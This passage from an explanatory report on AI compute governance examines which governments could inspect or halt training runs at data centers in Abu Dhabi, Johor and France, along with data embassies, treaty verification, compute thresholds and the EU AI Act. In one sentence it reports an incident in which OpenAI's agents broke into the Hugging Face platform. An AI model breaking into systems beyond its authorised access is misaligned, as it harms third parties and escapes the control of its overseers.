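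The estimates have several weaknesses besides the missing operators. Investment is a rough stand-in for compute, because a dollar buys different amounts of capacity in different countries. China publishes little about its data centers. A question about sovereign projects probably turns up government-backed projects more readily than commercial ones. And some of the listed operators, such as Equinix, mainly rent space to other companies, so a government that summoned them would learn little about what the machines were doing.

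The dataset's biggest problem is its age, since it ends in the third quarter of 2024. UNCTAD counted over $270 billion of foreign data center projects in 2025, equal to three quarters of the dataset's total value. ByteDance's $41 billion plan for Brazil is worth roughly ten times as much as all the Chinese-run projects outside China that Richardson and colleagues found.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

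The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi also postdates the dataset, and its parties belong to two governments.

- The host is the UAE. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.
- The owner is G42, which pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Given its ties to the Emirati state, owner and host are nearly the same party.
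- The operators of the first gigawatt are OpenAI and Oracle, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the Emirati president's website.
- The main tenant is to be OpenAI, if it signs the lease. TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up* reports that only American hyperscalers and cloud providers approved by both governments may use the campus.
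- The chip supplier is Nvidia, under American export rules.

The United States could obtain records of a training run most easily, because OpenAI and Oracle, which would have them, are American. According to The National (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made American control a condition for authorizing advanced data centers abroad, which could use only operators and cloud providers that Washington had approved. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting conditions on G42's chip license. G42 can see how much power the machines draw, which may reveal that a large run has begun but not what the model is. To learn more, the UAE would have to demand logs from the operators, who might ask Washington to support their refusal.

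The UAE could stop a training run faster than anyone, by cutting the power. The developer would lose little work if it had saved a recent copy of the model and had enough computers elsewhere to continue. Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop, probably under export control or emergency powers, but this might take days, and the companies could challenge the order in court. Refusing to license Nvidia's next shipment would not affect a run already under way. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into A:5, an export control group for trusted partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The move may also have weakened the threat of refusing licenses.

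Washington has less control over models that G42 might train on its own share of the chips. It could enforce the license conditions by refusing to allow further chip exports, but it could not give orders to an Emirati company as it can to OpenAI. An American request might succeed anyway, since the UAE has promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of chips, according to the Arab Times. If American companies bought a majority of G42, as they have discussed, Washington would also gain direct authority over its majority owners.

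Foreign inspectors would need the UAE's consent to enter the campus and check compliance with a treaty. The United States could offer the operators' records, but a rival such as China would have little reason to trust them without a visit. The campus is also close to Al Dhafra Air Base. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections become much harder when AI data centers are part of military installations, because inspectors might see sensitive information. The reported plan to disperse the campus would also make inspections harder, because inspectors would have to visit each site.

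### American-run sites in Johor and France

Consider an American hyperscaler's data center in Johor that rents some of its servers to a Chinese company. Four governments have some claim on it:

- Malaysia can inspect the building, cut the power and refuse permission to move the chips.
- The United States can demand the operator's records and make it drop the tenant, and since November its export rules have limited how much compute such a tenant may rent.
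- China can order the tenant to hand over its model or stop the project, wherever the servers are.
- Singapore can set conditions for its banks that use the site from across the strait.

Either Malaysia or the United States could stop the Chinese company's training run within days, but only Malaysia could admit treaty inspectors. Malaysian officials would get the training records only if the American operator or the Chinese company supplied them. The operator has local staff and billions of dollars of equipment in Johor, so it would hesitate to refuse.

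An American-run data center near Paris is subject to conflicting European and American laws. French police can search it with a court's permission, and under EU privacy law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. US authorities may use the CLOUD Act to order the same operator to hand the data over. Moving a French ministry's files from Virginia to the same company's servers in Paris strengthens French courts' claim on them but does not end the American claim.

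This conflict matters less for AI oversight than for privacy. Training logs mostly contain chip-hours and technical settings, not personal data, so an American regulator could usually ask for them without breaking European law. France could still stop a training run by cutting the power or closing the site, and a treaty inspector would need French consent, just as one in Malaysia would need Malaysian consent.

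### Data embassies

Some states give up part of their legal authority over servers on their territory. A data embassy is a set of servers abroad that the host country treats somewhat like diplomatic premises. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that its government could keep running if an attack destroyed its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server room without permission. Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law that can put foreign customers' data under the law of their own country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would offer foreign governments and companies similar terms for AI data centers.

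Estonia uses its data embassy for backup copies of public records, which matter little to other countries. A cluster that trained advanced AI under the same protection would worry them more, because the host would have given up its right to inspect it. Other governments would have to rely on the guest state's word, so a treaty would have to make the guest responsible for admitting inspectors. The host would still control the electricity, but switching it off would break the spirit of the agreement. Legal immunity also doesn't protect a site from attack, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain learned when Iranian drones damaged its site there.

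### Checking a treaty site by site

A treaty that limited large training runs would require checking that declared data centers follow the rules and that nobody has built undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes methods for both. Inspectors could use cameras to make sure that nobody tampers with or removes the chips. They could also compare a data center with its design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms for extra computers. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal suspicious buildings, and suppliers' records can show where the equipment went.

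Methods of monitoring a data center differ in which government's cooperation they need. Satellites need nobody's permission, and the supplier's home country can provide the supplier's records. Cameras, building plans and inspections need the host country's consent. A treaty between the United States and China could cover about 82% of recent AI compute if it applied only to data centers on their own territory, and about 91% if the United States also reported on the sites its companies run in other countries. Inspectors would still need each host's permission to visit those foreign sites.

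Oversight also depends on what else is in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that AI data centers be used only for AI, since inspectors cannot use power consumption to monitor AI work if other power-hungry computing runs beside it. It describes this as feasible within one or two years. A company that runs both kinds of computing at one site, as cloud providers often do, would have to separate them first.

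Smaller clusters are harder to find. The 29,000 H100s that can do 10^26 operations in 100 days draw about 40 megawatts with cooling, and newer chips would need less power. Epoch AI's search for large AI data centers still covers less than half of the world's AI compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters that would each look like an ordinary data center.

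### Strong models from less compute

A recent announcement from Anthropic makes hidden clusters look harder to find. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says he credited algorithms for many of the recent gains and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He also said that a rule based only on 10^26 operations had missed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform.

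Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 as a starting point. Since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors. A 10^25 training run lasting 100 days needs only about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, and thousands of ordinary data centers could supply that much power. An inspection system meant to catch every such run would have to cover a large part of the cloud industry.

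On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) soon called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors watched every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so an agreed pause could not last as long.

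Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that this year's better algorithms would let someone match it with about 10^26. If that is right, a cluster of 29,000 H100s is still the relevant size for today's most capable models, and searching for 40-megawatt sites would be worthwhile. But another threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the requirement to about 13 megawatts, and one more would cut it to about 4. Both sides are estimating from outside, because developers usually keep their training compute secret.

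Developers are also discussing limits that do not depend on compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each lab set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text, and stay within them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Satellites and power meters cannot measure loss, so a government would need the developer's own records. Limits of this kind would therefore favor the country where the developer is headquartered over the country that hosts its servers.

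### The EU's claim through its market

The EU hosts little of the world's AI compute, but its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company or its servers are. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

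A company that wants European customers must follow these rules even if it builds in Texas or Abu Dhabi. This is the best argument that the location of data centers matters little for oversight, but it applies mainly to finished products. The act exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, so the Commission has little power over a training run in progress or a model that a lab never sells in Europe. The Commission also has no right to send inspectors into a data center in Ohio.

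A company can avoid a market's rules by not releasing its products there. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulators. Few developers would give up all their European revenue, but a military laboratory has no such revenue, so market regulators could not influence it. Oversight of such a laboratory depends mostly on who controls its territory and chip supply.

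### The dispute over building abroad

Supporters of American data centers abroad argue that they extend Washington's influence. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data center operators may be the United States' most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad after export controls, and may matter more over time if other countries find substitutes for American chips. They expect that Washington will have to negotiate such claims with host countries. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the Abu Dhabi deal, dismissed the fear that its chips would end up in China. He said AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a security agreement with inspections would be enough, The National reported.

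American law covers a data center in Texas, the company that runs it and its chip purchases. In Abu Dhabi, the United States shares control with a government that can cut the power and whose people have physical access to the servers. They might try to copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The host government can also apply financial pressure. It is an OpenAI customer, and Lee reported that regional funds have discussed investing in the company, so OpenAI might hesitate to refuse a request for records even if nobody threatened its servers.

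Much of this disagreement depends on where the computers would otherwise go. Building in Abu Dhabi gives up some American control if the alternative is a site in Texas, but adds some if the alternative is a Chinese-run data center in the Gulf. A shortage of electricity in the United States complicates the comparison with Texas, because the Texan site might open a year later, and the United States would then be giving up some control to get the computers running sooner. The UAE's promise to finance equally large data centers in the United States reduces the risk, since Washington could freeze those assets if the UAE abused its position.

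Others welcome the spread because it gives more countries a say in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the concern that countries with few or no advanced chips have little prospect of influencing AI through them. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. Their domestic rules would matter if they hosted the supercomputers or cloud data centers that trained it. They could also matter if, for example, developers kept hiring people there to give the feedback that trains models. The paper also reviews the past role of developing countries in international rules on climate and intellectual property.

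Richardson and colleagues' findings suggest that hosting alone gives these countries a limited say. Foreign companies run projects that make up about 53% of the investment in their dataset, while domestic companies' projects make up only 11%. A host without access to the operator's records can shut a data center down, but it cannot judge whether a model inside is dangerous. It could demand this access in return for land and power, but a company in a hurry might then build in a neighboring country that asked for less.

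When large data centers are spread across more countries, a treaty also needs the cooperation of more governments. If each of ten host countries independently had a 95% chance of admitting inspectors, the chance that all ten would admit them is about 60%. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection could move its training to a country that refused.
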